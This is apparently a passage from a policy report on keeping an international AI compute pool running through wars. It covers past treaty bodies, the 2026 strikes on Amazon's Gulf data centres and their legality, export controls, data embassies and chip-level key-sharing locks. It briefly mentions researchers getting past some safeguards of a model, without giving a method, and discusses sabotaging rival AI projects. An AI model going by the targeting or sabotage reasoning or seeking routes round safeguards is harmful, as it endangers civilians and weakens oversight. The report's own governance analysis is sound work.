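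| ExoMars | Rocket and landing platform | ESA could stop its own part | Ended in 2022 |

### Why some of them kept Russia

Physical dependence is the usual explanation for why joint projects survive. It seems to protect a project when a break would immediately do serious harm to both sides. This fits the space station, which has people aboard and has to be kept in orbit every day. ESA also needed Russia to get the ExoMars rover to Mars as planned, but it gave up the launch and accepted a delay of years. The rover could wait in a clean room. Dependence can also be reduced, and American cargo spacecraft have shown since 2022 that they can raise the station's orbit too.

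Payment in kind made Russia harder to replace at ITER, because another member would have had to learn to build the magnet Russia was supplying and start again. Russian institutes also supplied equipment to CERN, but CERN found other suppliers. The deciding factor was how long a replacement would take, which for standard chips might be only months.

The exit terms help to explain why Russia stayed in ITER, where leaving would not have cancelled its construction bill. They explain less about the space station, which any partner could have left with a year's notice. At CERN the expiry date mattered more, because the council could end the agreement by declining to renew it for another five years. It did not have to accuse Russia of breaking the agreement, and it had time to reassign Russia's work first.

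CERN's members could also act without Russia, because an observer has no vote. ITER and the space station had no procedure for a majority to remove a partner, and China and India would have been unlikely to support one at ITER. This explanation fits all four results better than the others. But members with the power to exclude a country don't always use it. CERN's members could have ended the Dubna agreement as well and chose not to.

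Four projects are too few to separate these causes, since the ones that were hard to leave were also the ones that needed Russian hardware. CERN is a worrying precedent for a compute pool, because if each member's data centre can train models alone, the others can drop that member and lose only some capacity. The founders could make every site depend on the others, as on the space station, but then Arden could halt the whole pool in a war by withdrawing its part.

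### The OSCE's monitors

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of 57 states that includes Russia and Ukraine, sent a monitoring mission to Ukraine in March 2014. Its unarmed civilian monitors patrolled both sides of the front in the east and used cameras and drones. They published daily counts of explosions and other ceasefire violations, generally without saying who was responsible. The drones often lost their signals, probably because of jamming. A compute authority's remote sensors would face the same interference.

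The OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine evacuated its international staff after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its mandate ran until 31 March, and extending it required the agreement of all 57 OSCE states. Russia refused, so the mission had to close.

The OSCE's Ukrainian employees suffered most. Shelling killed one of them in Kharkiv in March 2022. The Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk arrested others, and courts there later sentenced three of them to 13 or 14 years in prison for treason or espionage. The OSCE protested that they had only done their jobs. Their legal immunity did not protect them, and as Ukrainian citizens in Russian-held territory they had nowhere safe to go.

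Russia controlled access to the Zaporizhzhia plant, but it couldn't end the IAEA's role there with a vote, because the agency's work did not depend on a short mandate that Russia could refuse to renew. A compute authority's mandate should likewise continue until the members decide to end it. Such a mandate achieves little alone, as in Iran, where the inspection agreement never expired but most sites are closed to inspectors.

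The OSCE had one instrument that didn't need consensus, the Moscow Mechanism, which lets a group of states appoint experts to investigate a human rights question even if the state concerned objects. Forty-five states used it in March 2022, and the experts reported in April on violations of humanitarian law in Ukraine. Russia did not cooperate, so the experts relied on other evidence. If a state refused to cooperate with a compute authority, the authority could similarly use satellite images and sales records, but its evidence would also be incomplete.

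### Wars between members and wars outside the membership

In some of these cases, both warring countries were members of the body. In others, one member was fighting a non-member country and the remaining members took sides.

| Body | Who was fighting | Impartiality | Inviolability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, Ukraine | Two members | Largely kept by the staff; board took a position | Partial: staff protected but exposed to attack | Kept, with restricted access |
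| IAEA, Iran | Iran against two other members | Disputed | Inspectors withdrew unharmed; inspected sites bombed | Lost except at Bushehr |
| OSCE mission | Two participating states | Largely kept until it closed | Lost | Lost |
| CERN | An observer against an associate member | Given up | Kept | Kept for the remaining countries |
| ITER | One member against an outsider | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Space station | One partner against an outsider | Kept | Kept | Kept |

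ITER and the space station have the best records, but Ukraine was not a member of either in its own right, so it had no vote to use against Russia and no share of its own to defend. Both projects' hardware was also far from the fighting, in France and in orbit. If Arden and Brava both belonged to a compute pool, every meeting would include a government that wanted the other's account closed.

The difference in results could, however, come from the kind of work rather than from who belonged to each body. All three cases of war between members involve monitors who needed access to places under fire, while ITER and the space station are joint projects at a safe distance. A closer test would be a shared installation on neutral ground whose members fought each other. SESAME, a regional particle accelerator in Jordan, has both Iran and Israel as members. But it is a small scientific machine, and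 sanctions had long made it hard for Iran to pay its dues, so either government would lose far less by giving it up than by giving up a large share of a frontier compute pool.

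## Attacks on data centres and the legal protection they have

Unlike ITER and the space station, data centres have come under fire. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

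### The strikes in the Gulf and in Tehran

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. It first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, 404 Media reported. On 2 March it blamed drones. Drones had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to the statement in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used on the fires caused further damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes, at second hand, an internal Amazon document with a slightly milder account, in which one Dubai site took a direct hit that put 14 racks of servers out of action, while another suffered an indirect hit and a smaller fire.

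Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into several "availability zones", data centres with their own power, cooling and network, so that the region should keep working if one zone fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. Zones are far enough apart that a fire should not affect more than one, but they typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other, so an air campaign can hit several. Banks, payment firms and the delivery platform Careem reported outages. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and had its services back the next day.

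Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility (Desmarais, 2026). It said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, a claim on which Amazon declined to comment. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian state media also said the US military was using AI hosted on AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence shows that the damaged sites hosted such work.

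More attacks followed, some known only from Iranian claims. On 1 April Iranian missiles hit the Bahraini headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company whose site housed AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026). Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of a drone strike instead. A second AWS zone in Bahrain failed that month, taking the whole region offline. Iran also claimed strikes on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and on Microsoft sites, but Microsoft denied any hits. On 21 July Iranian media announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* found no independent confirmation, and the outage could neither confirm nor refute the claim because the region had already been offline for months.

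Data centres in Tehran came under attack too. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two on 5 March. On 11 March a strike hit a centre linked to Bank Sepah that held pay records for the Revolutionary Guard and the army, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Iranian media said a strike on 5 April hit the data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iran's national AI platform, according to News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). Of all these sites, the Sharif centre most resembles a national stock of AI compute.

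On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The Iranian agency ABNA, a partisan source, cites the Wall Street Journal in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* as reporting that Amazon had restored only five of more than 130 services in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. ABNA also says that work on OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project has stopped completely, but analysts quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) knew of no broad stoppage at the Gulf's big AI building sites.

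In October the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority", which would punish governments and firms that gave money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran.

### The legal test, applied to a commercial cloud

Under the law of war, a building is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. The definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but the definition binds them as customary law. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies it to the March strikes. An attacker has to work through five questions:

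1. *Use*: are armed forces using this particular building, or will they?
2. *Contribution*: does that use make an effective contribution to military action?
3. *Advantage*: would destroying the building bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time?
4. *Proportionality*: would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with that advantage?
5. *Precautions*: has the attacker done everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce the harm, for instance by using another weapon?

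Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon don't settle the first question, because the test applies to the building, not the company. American rules also require most military data to be kept in the United States or on American bases, unless an official authorises an exception. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the aim of the strikes was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. The law doesn't allow strikes for that purpose, because an attacker has to know what a building is for before bombing it.

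The second condition is fairly easy to meet, since storing intelligence or running targeting software is enough. But the contribution has to be real, and according to one expert study, the object must be closely connected to the fighting. Bank Sepah's pay records are a hard case under that standard, because soldiers need wages, but late pay affects the fighting less directly than a shortage of shells.

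A definite advantage can be small. If an army keeps copies of its data in three places, destroying one still helps its enemy a little, but the smaller gain justifies less harm to civilians.

Lawyers disagree most about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that a building with some military use is a military objective as a whole, and that the attacker doesn't have to count the civilian servers inside as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count them. On either view, harm from losing a service counts if it injures people, as when a hospital can't reach its records, but being unable to check a bank balance doesn't.

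Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further than the ICRC. They think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, and might have been unlawful even if the data centres were proven to have military uses, because a drone can't hit only the military servers in a hall. Just Security reaches no conclusion because the facts about how the centres were used aren't public. SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centres should never be lawful targets, but wants operators to separate military from civilian work so that the centres don't become targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a lawyer interviewed by The Intercept, thinks a centre that supports the Pentagon's joint cloud programme can be lawfully targeted.

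Part of the dispute would disappear if outsiders could see which data centre ran which work. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) points out that cloud providers move work between sites according to demand and keep the details secret. This leaves little evidence to support the presumption that a site is civilian, and an attacker who wants to believe it is military can easily do so.

A company that loses its data centre will probably bear the loss itself. Abuwasel compares the strikes to the US Navy's cutting of a British company's telegraph cables during the war of 1898 to stop Spanish military messages. An arbitration tribunal decided in 1923 that the US owed the company nothing, partly because the company's Spanish concession obliged it to carry official messages.

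### The same test for a shared training site

Suppose the compute pool's 1,000,000 chips are all at one site in a country at peace. Brava's army uses 1,000 of them for three weeks to train a model that finds Arden's tanks in drone footage.

The site counts as being in military use only while the run lasts. Kalpouzos says the test is what the facility is doing at the time of the attack, and Just Security agrees that having trained a model in the past isn't enough. Arden's pilots would therefore have to know the pool's timetable, because the site could be civilian in January, a possible target in February and civilian again in March, unless Brava's army had booked more time.

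The tank model clearly contributes to military action. The advantage of stopping it is less clear, because Brava also owns 500,000 chips and could start again on those. Arden would gain a delay, plus any harm that losing the pool did to Brava's other military work.

Proportionality would probably protect the pool less than it protects a commercial cloud, because few people depend on a training site from hour to hour. Payments and deliveries stopped within hours when Amazon's zones failed. If a training site failed, its users would lose research and the members would lose expensive chips. On the American and Israeli view, the loss of the other 999,000 chips would not count as civilian harm, which leaves the harm to technicians in the building and to neighbours. A pool that also ran hospital systems would have more legal protection, but an attack on it could then harm patients.

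The duty to take precautions before an attack protects the pool better than it protects Amazon's data centres. The pool's operators record who runs each job, and they could end Brava's within seconds if Arden complained. Amazon would be very unlikely to do the same for Iran. If Arden bombed the site without first asking the operators to end the job, it would struggle to show that the attack was necessary. It might reply that a complaint would have revealed how it knew about the job.

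The director could also tell both governments which civilian services depended on each building. An attacker only has to weigh harm it can foresee, and after such a notice it couldn't claim not to know about those services. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises companies in conflict zones to publish similar information.

Even a pool with no military users could be a lawful target under American doctrine, which also allows attacks on objects that sustain a war effort economically, such as the oil that pays for it. Most other governments and many lawyers reject this view, but Arden might use it to argue that the pool became a target because Brava's civilian work there freed Brava's own chips for the war.

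### What a treaty could add

Existing treaties give some places more protection than the ordinary test does, in return for conditions on their use.

| Protected place | Main condition | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Demilitarised zone (Additional Protocol I) | No fighters, no hostile use of buildings, no activity linked to the military effort | A serious breach by one side releases the other |
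| Hospital (Geneva Conventions) | No acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties | After a warning, normally with a time limit, that has no effect |
| Cultural property on the enhanced list (1999 protocol to the Hague Convention) | A declaration that nobody will use it for military purposes, and approval by a committee of states | Its use makes it a military objective and attack is the only feasible way to end that use |
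| Nuclear power station (Additional Protocol I) | Normal operation | It gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attack is the only feasible way to end that |

The demilitarised zone has the clearest rule but the weakest defence against cheating. Brava's three-week job on a thousandth of the chips would be an activity linked to the military effort, so Arden could claim that its promise no longer bound it. Arden is also a member and could cause a breach itself. If its army ran a job in the pool, the site would become a possible target for Brava. An officer who wanted a pretext could open an account under a false name and plant evidence against the enemy.

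This is why the rule for hospitals is a better model. Arden would have to identify the job and give the authority time to stop it, perhaps 24 hours, before the special protection lapsed. The ordinary test would still apply after that. The treaty could add the threshold for nuclear power stations, so that a single small job would never be enough to end the protection. The drawback is that an army would know how much military work it could run at a data centre without losing that protection.

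Physical separation would limit the damage further. If the pool kept its chips in twenty buildings a few kilometres apart, with 50,000 in each, and recorded every move of a member's work between buildings, Brava's army would endanger only 5% of the pool. Customary law already requires states to keep military objectives away from civilians where feasible. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that can stand apart from Amazon's civilian halls.

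A ban on military work needs outside checks, because neither belligerent will believe the other's promise. Auditors accepted by both sides could sample jobs and publish whether they found a breach. They would struggle as much as the pool's own reviewers to tell civilian from military work, but a clean audit would provide some evidence for the presumption of civilian status.

Marking compute sites would add less protection, because an emblem, like the red cross on a roof, shows a status that the law already grants. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a machine-readable sign that would identify the computer systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations as protected. Hickey and colleagues report that a deployment of the prototype was announced in July 2026. Governments would have to give compute sites a protected status before an emblem could show it.

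An attacker has less reason to spare a data centre than to spare wounded soldiers, monuments or nuclear reactors. Both armies have wounded soldiers, a ruined monument can't be replaced, and a damaged reactor can poison the attacker's own territory. None of these reasons applies to a data centre, and the enemy might soon use it. Important states are also missing from the stricter treaties. The United States, China and Russia, for example, have not joined the 1999 protocol on cultural property. Protection created by the authority's own treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The treaty could at least oblige an attacker to pay for the chips, whereas the telegraph cable company could not obtain compensation.

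### Where to put the chips

A neutral country is the obvious host for the whole pool, but it has to be neutral in practice as well as in law. Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American bases, and it listed commercial sites as "enemy technology infrastructure". A host with no foreign bases, and no military contracts in the same buildings as the pool, would be safer. Keeping the pool in one country would still give attackers a single target and put the site under the host government's control.

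Spreading the pool among many members would make a total loss unlikely. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of destruction during a war. With one site, the pool has a 10% chance of losing everything. With ten equal sites whose fates are independent, the chance of losing at least one is:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The average loss is 10% of the chips in both cases, but with ten sites the members face a likely loss they can absorb instead of a small risk of disaster. This assumes that the risk to each site is independent, and Amazon found in the UAE that this assumption can fail. Ten sites in one region, or in ten members of the same alliance, could all be attacked in the same week. Dispersal also makes large training runs harder, because data has to travel between distant sites. It also means that more hosts could interfere with the machines without using force.

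The authority should keep copies of members' models and data on a different continent from the chips. Amazon permanently lost only what existed solely in the damaged zones. Laws that require certain data to stay inside a country may have kept some customers from copying it abroad, so the compute treaty would have to override such laws for the pool.

The members could also put the chips of mutually hostile states side by side, so that neither state could bomb the other's chips without hitting its own. If a pool held 400,000 of Arden's chips and 200,000 of Brava's in the same halls, and Arden bombed those halls, it would destroy twice as much of its own computing power as of Brava's. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, Arden's chips would be worth about $12.4 billion.

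This deterrent works badly against Arden, the stronger side. Destroying the pool has the same effect on the balance as suspending both members from it, so Arden's lead would grow. Brava would be deterred, because it relies on the pool more. The arrangement would restrain Arden only if Arden depended on the pool at least as much as Brava does, in proportion to each side's own chips.

Mixed halls also go against the legal advice to keep military and civilian users apart. If a university's servers stood between those of the two armies, they would start to look like a shield. A hall that held only the two belligerents' chips would avoid this problem, but it would clearly be a military objective.

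### Leaving the sites open to sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the vulnerability of AI sites is useful because it gives each government a reason not to seek dominance over the others by building superintelligence. Rivals could sabotage such a project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

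Inviolability would remove that threat. The conflict between the two ideas is sharpest for a single world laboratory like MAGIC, because a government that suspected its rivals of capturing the laboratory would have promised not to attack it. Conditional protection can partly reconcile them, if a site stays off limits only while inspectors from both sides confirm that nobody is training a model above the agreed limit. But inspections tend to stop early in a war, so the protection would lapse when the site most needed it.

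Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. A government can't see clearly how close its rival is to superintelligence, so it is hard to say what should trigger an attack. An attack might also only delay the rival's project.

The Gulf strikes partly support both sides of that argument. A few drones put Amazon's sites out of service for more than half a year, so disabling a data centre is cheap. Yet Careem was running again in a day. A frontier training run couldn't move so easily, because very few places have 100,000 spare chips and the power for them, and a delay of months could matter a lot in a close race. But a developer that had copied its intermediate results elsewhere would lose time, not the model.

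The threat may also weaken as builders respond to it. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for a huge AI campus and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A government that relied on the threat of sabotage to deter its rivals would want them to stop building such shelters, though a compute authority would want the same protection for its own chips.

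Sabotage could also escalate. Four days after the strikes on Amazon, data centres in Tehran were burning, and within two weeks Iranian media had published a list of 29 more targets. Those countries were already at war, so this doesn't show that sabotage in peacetime would start one. It does suggest that the argument would do little to restrain Arden and Brava once they were fighting. Arden could call any large run in the pool a bid for superintelligence and attack it, and the other members would lose their chips too because they were in the same building.

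## Host state, chip suppliers and access keys

A government can stop a compute pool without bombing it by sending in the police, cutting the power, refusing an export licence or blocking a bank transfer. These steps leave the chips intact in case it changes its mind. Countries not fighting in the war can take most of these steps too.

The table gives rough estimates of how long the 1,000,000-chip pool from the earlier examples could keep running after losing one thing it depends on. The estimates assume ordinary preparations and no help from other governments.

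| What the pool needs | Who controls it now | How long the pool could run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission under the host state's law | Host government, courts and police | Hours or days |
| Electricity | Host state's grid and fuel suppliers | One or two days on diesel, at most |
| Network links | Telecoms companies in the host state and its neighbours | Loaded jobs could finish; remote users lose access at once |
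| New chips and spare parts | Mainly Nvidia and TSMC, under US export rules | Several years, while falling behind |
| Software updates | Mainly Nvidia | Months, with growing security risks |
| Payments | Banks, payment networks and sanctions authorities | As long as its cash in the host state lasts |

A monitoring body could run its office on a small generator, but it would still need visas for its inspectors and a network for its remote meters.

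### The host state's law

Swift, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, is a cooperative under Belgian law, and no treaty gives it immunity. In March 2012 the EU banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift (2012) announced on 15 March that the Belgian treasury had confirmed it had to comply. The cut-off was due to take effect two days later, according to Zawya's *SWIFT Cuts Off Sanctioned Iranian Banks From Global Payment System*. Iranian banks that the EU had not sanctioned stayed connected.

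Swift did not give in to every demand. In 2014, during the crisis over Crimea, the British government in particular pressed it to disconnect Russia. That October, Swift described itself as "a neutral global cooperative company set up under Belgian law", according to Banking Day. It refused to respond to "individual calls and pressure", according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It "Has No Authority" To Unplug Russia Or Israel*. No law required Swift to disconnect Russia, and Russian banks kept their access.

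The EU passed such a law on 1 March 2022, a few days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It banned financial messaging services to listed Russian banks from 12 March (EUR-Lex). Swift disconnected seven banks, and its statement about this also called the cooperative "politically neutral" (Swift, 2022). The EU at first left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled many of Europe's payments for Russian energy. A host state that cut off part of a compute pool would probably also spare the services it needed.

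Swift's claim of neutrality has some substance. In its explanation of sanctions, Swift says it has no authority to decide on them and cannot choose which jurisdiction's rules to follow. It therefore doesn't judge who is right in a war. But it applies European law to everyone, and the Iranian and Russian governments have no vote on that law.

Governments other than the host can also apply pressure. In May 2018 the US Treasury threatened sanctions on financial messaging services unless they disconnected Iran's central bank and other listed banks by 4 November, according to a memo by FDD (2018), an American think tank hostile to the Iran nuclear deal. The EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but Swift suspended some Iranian banks that November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A compute authority in a neutral country could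 face the same choice if a foreign government controlled something the authority couldn't replace.

### Electricity and network links

The pool's million chips would need 700 megawatts, before cooling. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running them all for a day would take:

$$700{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h} \times 0.25\ \text{litres/kWh} = 4.2\ \text{million litres}$$

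That is 140 tanker lorries a day, each carrying 30,000 litres. Few sites of this size would have enough generators to burn that much fuel. The operators would more likely save the intermediate results of any training, switch off most of the chips, and keep only the storage and security systems running.

A hostile host government could cut the authority's power and describe the cut as rationing. If war had disrupted the country's fuel imports, this might be true, and the authority would struggle to prove that the government had singled it out.

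Network links matter less to a training run than to the people using the pool. Once the operators have loaded the code and data, a run can continue for weeks without an outside connection. But if the links were cut, a ministry in Brava that submits its jobs remotely would lose access immediately, as would a hospital that relies on a finished model in the pool. Satellite links could carry commands and small files, but large datasets would need fibre, and if the host was landlocked, all its fibre links abroad would cross other countries.

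### New chips and spare parts

A pool in a neutral country is still subject to American export rules, which can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because they contain American technology. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes how the controls on AI chips, aimed at American adversaries in 2022, were tightened in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the caps in May 2025 and announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia the same month. The Emirati deal included a plan to allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. American policy towards the Emirates had changed from limiting chip exports to planning large ones within four months, without either country going to war.

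An embargo on chips would work slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. Many faults need only a restart, so the true loss is probably lower. Even at 9%, a pool of 1,000,000 chips would have about 750,000 working chips after three years without a delivery.

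Under an embargo on new chips, the pool would lose more from falling behind the frontier than from chips breaking down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. If that continued, a pool that could handle a leading training run when the embargo began would have only a sixteenth of the compute needed for one after two years, even if all its chips still worked. This shortfall would matter less to a belligerent with no other source of new chips, because its own chips would be ageing too.

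The US Commerce Department can stop a delivery without publishing a new rule by sending the exporter an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. In June 2026 the department used one to restrict access to finished AI models.

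### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It did not order the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the restriction covered even the company's own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check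 users' nationality in real time. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of its own product, argues that the technique exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said the order had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

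On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models, with a licence "no longer required" in the wording quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised the government computing power for official testing and earlier access to future models.

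Lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is hard to say Anthropic has released the technology to a user who sees the model's answers but never its code or internal numbers. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, 11 days into Anthropic's suspension of the models, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

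A similar letter could be worse for a compute pool that rented American cloud capacity. Under the order's definition of "foreign person", most of an international body's staff would count as foreign, as would the body itself unless it was incorporated in the United States. The operators might have to stop work on their own machines.

A pool could at least obey such an order more selectively than Anthropic did, because it would know which government was behind most accounts. This would spare other members, but it would also make the order politically easier to issue. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that American companies lost Fable 5 along with everybody else, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. If a government could close Brava's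 account alone, few people outside Brava would complain.

### Software updates and payments

Nvidia supplies most of the software that makes its chips usable, from firmware to the libraries researchers use. If it stopped sending updates, the existing versions would keep working, but known security holes would stay open, and within months new training software might no longer run on the old versions. In wartime the security holes would be the more serious problem, because both sides' intelligence services would be looking for them. The authority could manage without updates for a while if Nvidia agreed to hand over the source code and the authority hired engineers who understood it.

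Payments are easier to prepare for. A pool could keep enough of the host's currency in a local bank to cover six months of wages and electricity bills without an international transfer. To pay Nvidia, it would still need foreign banks, and any of them could refuse for fear of American sanctions.

### What an agreement with the host can secure

The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States covers some of the same problems. American officials may not enter the headquarters district to perform official duties without the Secretary-General's consent. If electricity or other public services fail, the American authorities must give the UN's needs the same importance as those of essential US government agencies. A compute authority could copy this clause, although in a shortage a host would find it much harder to supply 700 megawatts than to power an office building.

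The headquarters agreement has protected the UN against the US Congress, though with difficulty. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration under the agreement, but the American government refused. In June 1988 an American judge kept the mission open because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement. But that November the government denied the organisation's leader, Yasser Arafat, a visa to address the General Assembly, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

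A compute pool can't move its chips to another country at short notice, so its agreement with the host state would have to hold in wartime. It would have to bar police from entering, guarantee an agreed share of electricity, stop the host from ordering a member's account closed unless the UN Security Council requires it, and provide visas for engineers from both belligerents. Because this agreement would bind only the host, the authority would need a separate one with the United States and other supplier states, promising licences for parts and updates during a war and several months' notice before any change. The United States might agree if it had a large say in the pool, but other members might then have merely swapped one kind of American control for another.

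### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of computers that one country controls on another country's territory, with legal protection like that of an embassy. Estonia signed the first data embassy agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, and keeps copies of important state records in a government data centre there. Estonia decides who may see the data, and Luxembourg's authorities may not search the equipment.

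Estonia wanted the copies so that its government could keep working if an enemy attacked or occupied the country. The agreement doesn't appear to have a separate clause on what happens if Luxembourg is at war too. Both countries belong to NATO, so an attack on Estonia could easily bring Luxembourg into the war on Estonia's side, which Estonia would find acceptable. The negotiators had little reason to plan for a war between the two countries because it is so unlikely.

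The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives ordinary embassies clearer protection. A host state must respect and protect an embassy's premises, property and archives even in an armed conflict. Estonia's agreement borrows ideas from that convention, but servers are not a diplomatic mission, so it is uncertain whether the wartime rule would apply to them. A compute authority should therefore write the rule into its own agreement.

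A data embassy would suit a monitoring body's register of chips, or the ledger of each member's computing time. Both would fit in a few racks, and a country at peace could hold a second copy. It would help less with a stock of chips, because even if the host promised not to enter the hall, someone outside would still control the power supply.

### Stockpiles and several suppliers

At $31,000 per chip, a reserve of 100,000 spare chips would cost about $3.1 billion and replace roughly a year's losses at the 9% rate. Chips kept in a warehouse would lose much of their value before anyone used them, so the authority could instead install all of them from the start and accept that the pool would shrink during an embargo. It makes more sense to stockpile power supplies, cables and cooling pumps, which age more slowly.

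Buying from several suppliers helps only if different governments control them. Suppose each government has a 20% chance of blocking sales during a war. With two American suppliers, the pool has a 20% chance of losing all its new chips. With one American and one Chinese supplier, the chance of losing both is 4% and the chance of losing exactly one is 32%, assuming the two governments decide independently.

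Using both American and Chinese chips adds continuing costs, because engineers have to adapt software to each type and can't easily combine them in one large training run. The United States also warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei AI chips could breach its export rules, so buying from China might put the American supply at risk. In a war between the two countries, each one's decision whether to keep supplying chips would hardly be independent of the other's.

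### A lock with five key holders

None of these measures would stop a host state from seizing the chips and using them, but a technical lock might. Ansari describes a proposed design in which small security blocks inside a chip count down an allowance of computation. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number, which someone must sign with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in its circuits. If the allowance runs out before a valid signature arrives, the chip stops.

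A treaty could split the secret key among five holders so that any three could sign. The mathematics is fairly simple. Let the key be the number *s*, and hide it in a parabola:

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$$

Each holder receives one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, and therefore *s*. Two holders acting together learn nothing about *s*, because their two points fit parabolas with every possible value of it. Newer methods let three holders sign without assembling the whole key.

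With a 3-of-5 lock, any three keyholders can approve a training run, and it takes three refusals to block one. Suppose Arden, Brava and three countries at peace each hold a key. In peacetime, no single country or pair of countries can stop the pool, but three friendly governments could approve any run, including one the treaty banned. Requiring four approvals would make this harder, but it would also let Arden and a single ally stop the whole pool.

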